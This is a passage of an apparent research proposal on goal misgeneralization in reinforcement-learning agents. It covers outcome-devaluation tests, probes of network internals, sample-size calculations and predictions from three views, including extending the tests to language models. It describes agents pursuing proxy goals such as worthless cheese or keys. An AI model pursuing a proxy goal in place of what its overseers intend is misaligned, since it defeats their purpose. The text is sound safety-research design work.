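Moving the cheese shows where an agent goes, but not whether it would still go there if the cheese lost its value. Animal learning researchers test this with *outcome devaluation*. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive by feeding the rat until it is full or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an unpleasant injection of lithium chloride. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn anything new about the result. If the rat presses less, it was pressing for the food, whereas if it presses as much as before, pressing has become a habit. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press less after moderate training but carry on as before after extensive training.

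*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a version of the outcome-devaluation test for AI agents. The experimenter trains one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for much longer, devalues the outcome in a separate phase, and tests both without feedback. Schulz and Scheuber note that five attempts to create habits in healthy people through longer training failed, so it may not produce habits in every learner.

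If an agent walks the whole route through a maze and finds the cheese worthless, ordinary learning will weaken every step along the way. The agent must therefore discover the change without walking the whole route. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, solved this problem by using two rewarded places, worth 4 and 2. After the agents had learned to go to the better one, its reward dropped to 1, and the agents trained only in a small area around it that they could not leave. An agent that can combine the new reward with what it already knows should then head for the other place from anywhere outside that area.

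They compared three simple planners on a grid, with ten runs each. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted to the change. It updated its estimates for squares chosen at random from the whole grid. The second updated only the square it was in, so it never revised its estimates for the rest of the grid. The third predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions still assumed that it would follow its old policy. Two planning agents with neural networks, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted poorly, as did a third, MuZero, in earlier work. The planner in the crossed design would therefore have to recompute its whole route from the latest reward predictions.

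The procedure is general enough for this experiment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) notes that it can evaluate almost all reinforcement-learning algorithms. *The LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced the procedure, reports that it can identify model-based behaviour even in agents that learn slowly because of poor settings, so imperfect tuning would matter less here than in the other probes. But Wan and colleagues draw no conclusion about an agent that never mastered the original task.

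The maze would need a second, smaller reward from the start of training, because an agent loses nothing by walking to worthless cheese if no other reward is available. A control copy of each agent would go through the same extra phase with the cheese at its full value. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the training procedure's running statistics and stored experience can affect later learning, so both copies need the same statistics and experience.

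In keys-and-chests, the experimenter could make the chests worthless and see whether the agent still collects keys. If it does, its pursuit of keys no longer depends on the value of the chests they open. Repeating this test at each value of $\lambda$ would show whether how far back credit extends also affects this dependence.

An agent that keeps walking to worthless cheese may still have the cheese as its goal, in the sense that it competently steers towards it. Devaluation shows only whether the pursuit depends on the current reward. Most model-free agents will probably fail the test, so it may do little more than separate the planner from the rest. Calling their behaviour habitual would also be premature. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action can come from planning, habit or both, and that recent accounts link habits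 to repetition rather than to model-free learning.

### Looking inside the agents

The agents receive separate maps of walls, keys and chests, so a simple internal test is to blank out one map and count how often the preferred move changes. The result is in the same units for every algorithm, whereas the raw outputs of a DQN agent and a PPO agent mean different things. In keys-and-chests, agents see an empty key map during training whenever they have collected all the keys. But a cheese maze level ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, so an empty cheese map never occurs in training, and a change in behaviour there might be only a reaction to an unfamiliar input.

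The planner's reward network is easier to interpret because the experimenter can check directly whether it predicts reward for stepping into an empty corner. Maps of each pixel's influence are a common tool for interpreting the other agents, but Langosco and colleagues found it hard to tell whether a pixel's influence was positive or negative. They also could not use the maps to rule out that the coin had some influence on the CoinRun critic.

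Disabling part of a network gives stronger evidence, because the input stays the same. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most informative part of their devaluation test, since simple tasks have many solutions and behaviour alone does little to narrow them down. The method works only if the experimenter can tell which part to disable. A small network that learned everything from one reward may not have separate parts for planning and habit.

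### How many runs

Suppose that 60% of the runs with one algorithm are proxy-seeking and 80% with another. The usual formula for the number of runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{\left[\,1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\,\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two proportions and $\bar p$ is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting one that does. With 0.6 and 0.8 this gives

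$$n = \frac{(1.270 + 0.532)^2}{0.04} \approx 81.2$$

so each arm needs 82 runs. With ten runs per arm, the chance of detecting the same difference would be only about 16%.

Sixteen arms of 82 runs each make 1,312 runs. They would take about 875 hours at the 40 minutes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed for a PPO run in the cheese maze, which is less than the 1,200 hours they spent on their main experiments. The other algorithms may well be slower, and the tuning runs would roughly double the total. Each arm also needs 82 competent runs, so if a quarter of its runs fail, it needs about 110 runs in all.

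Comparing all six algorithms under backpropagation involves 15 pairs, and a standard correction for that many tests raises the number of runs needed to about 149 per arm. Testing whether the algorithm's effect depends on the weight rule takes roughly twice as many runs per arm as detecting an equally large difference between two arms, because the result combines the uncertainty of four arms instead of two.

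Using each set of starting weights once in every arm may reduce the number of runs needed, because the experimenter can then compare runs in pairs. In the most favourable case, where every set of weights that produces a proxy-seeking run under the first algorithm also produces one under the second, about 37 pairs would be enough. The pairs would also show how much the starting weights affect the learned goal.

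### What three views predict

People would predict different results depending on whether they expect the reward and the data, credit assignment, or the network's architecture to determine an agent's goal.

| Test | Reward and data decide | Credit assignment decides | Architecture decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different algorithms, shared experience | Same goals | Different goals | Same goals |
| Different weight rules, matched reward and step size | Same goals | Different goals | Same goals |
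| Higher $\lambda$ in keys-and-chests | No change in attachment to keys | A change, larger when chests are far away | No change |
| Rising share of levels with misplaced cheese | All arms switch to the cheese at about the same share | Algorithms switch at different shares | Networks switch at different shares |
| Different network, same algorithm and experience | Same goals | Mostly the same goals | Different goals |

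The last row needs extra runs with a second network, such as one with convolutional layers, which process neighbouring squares together. The crossed design alone can't test the architecture view because it uses the same network throughout. The table leaves out devaluation because all of these views are compatible with a planner adapting to a new reward more easily than other agents.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a discussion on an online forum, gives a reason to expect the architecture to matter most. A simple goal, such as "go to the end of the level", fixes fewer of a network's parameters than a complicated one, so more settings of the network produce it. Almost any method of searching for a good setting should be more likely to find the simple goal. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. If so, the learning algorithm could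 affect the goal by strengthening some habits before others. The discussion also includes a proposal to train a few hundred copies of a network and examine how their solutions are distributed, which the runs described here would allow.

If algorithms still learned different goals after training on the same experience with matched reward and equal tuning, that would count against the view that reward and data determine the goal. It would also count against that view if attachment to keys changed with $\lambda$ and the change grew with the distance to the chests. The architecture view would be weakened if changing the algorithm made a difference but changing the network did not.

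The credit-assignment view would lose support if neither the $\lambda$ test nor the algorithm comparison showed a difference. But a null result needs a large sample to be convincing. With 82 runs in each of two arms, and 70% of the runs in each arm proxy-seeking, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 14 percentage points either way, so the experiment could miss a moderate effect. The views can also each be partly right. If proxy-seeking rates differed by 10 points between algorithms and by 40 between networks, that would show that credit assignment matters, but less than architecture does.

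### Would the results carry over to large models?

A small maze agent starts with random weights and learns everything from one reward, whereas a large language model has already learned from a huge amount of text before reinforcement learning adjusts it. That text includes the fact that keys open chests, so the model might never collect useless keys, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Credit assignment might have less influence on such a model because there is less left to learn. Or it might have more, if the model already contains several possible goals and a slight difference in credit determines which one training strengthens. Brown and Young's finding that early values persist through later training is a reason to consider the effect of pretraining, but it doesn't show which of these outcomes to expect.

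Repeating the $\lambda$ test on language models looks feasible. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) uses traces with an adjustable $\lambda$ to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The method improved their reasoning and made their answers much shorter. It also selects which earlier tokens receive credit, so an experimenter would have to keep that selection fixed while changing $\lambda$. The task should use invented objects instead of keys and chests, so that the model can't rely on what it learned about them in pretraining.

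Language models would need an extra control. Schulz and Scheuber recommend a *told copy*, an untrained copy of the model given a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experimenter can't tell whether the behaviour came from the training or from what the model had already read about such situations. The copy first has to show on a separate task that it can use such a description, because a small model may not be able to.

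One of their earlier experiments suggests how to control experience in a language model. They trained pairs of identical copies of a small model. Both copies in a pair took the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. They have not yet run a told copy, so they consider the result untested against this alternative. The same pairing could be used to vary $\lambda$ while holding actions and rewards fixed.

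If the maze experiments found an effect of credit assignment, they would show that an algorithm can influence an agent's goal when the reward is consistent with more than one goal. The size and direction of the effect could easily differ in a pretrained model. Finding no effect in mazes would be even harder to generalize to pretrained models, because a small network may have too few ways to represent a goal for the credit rule to make a difference.
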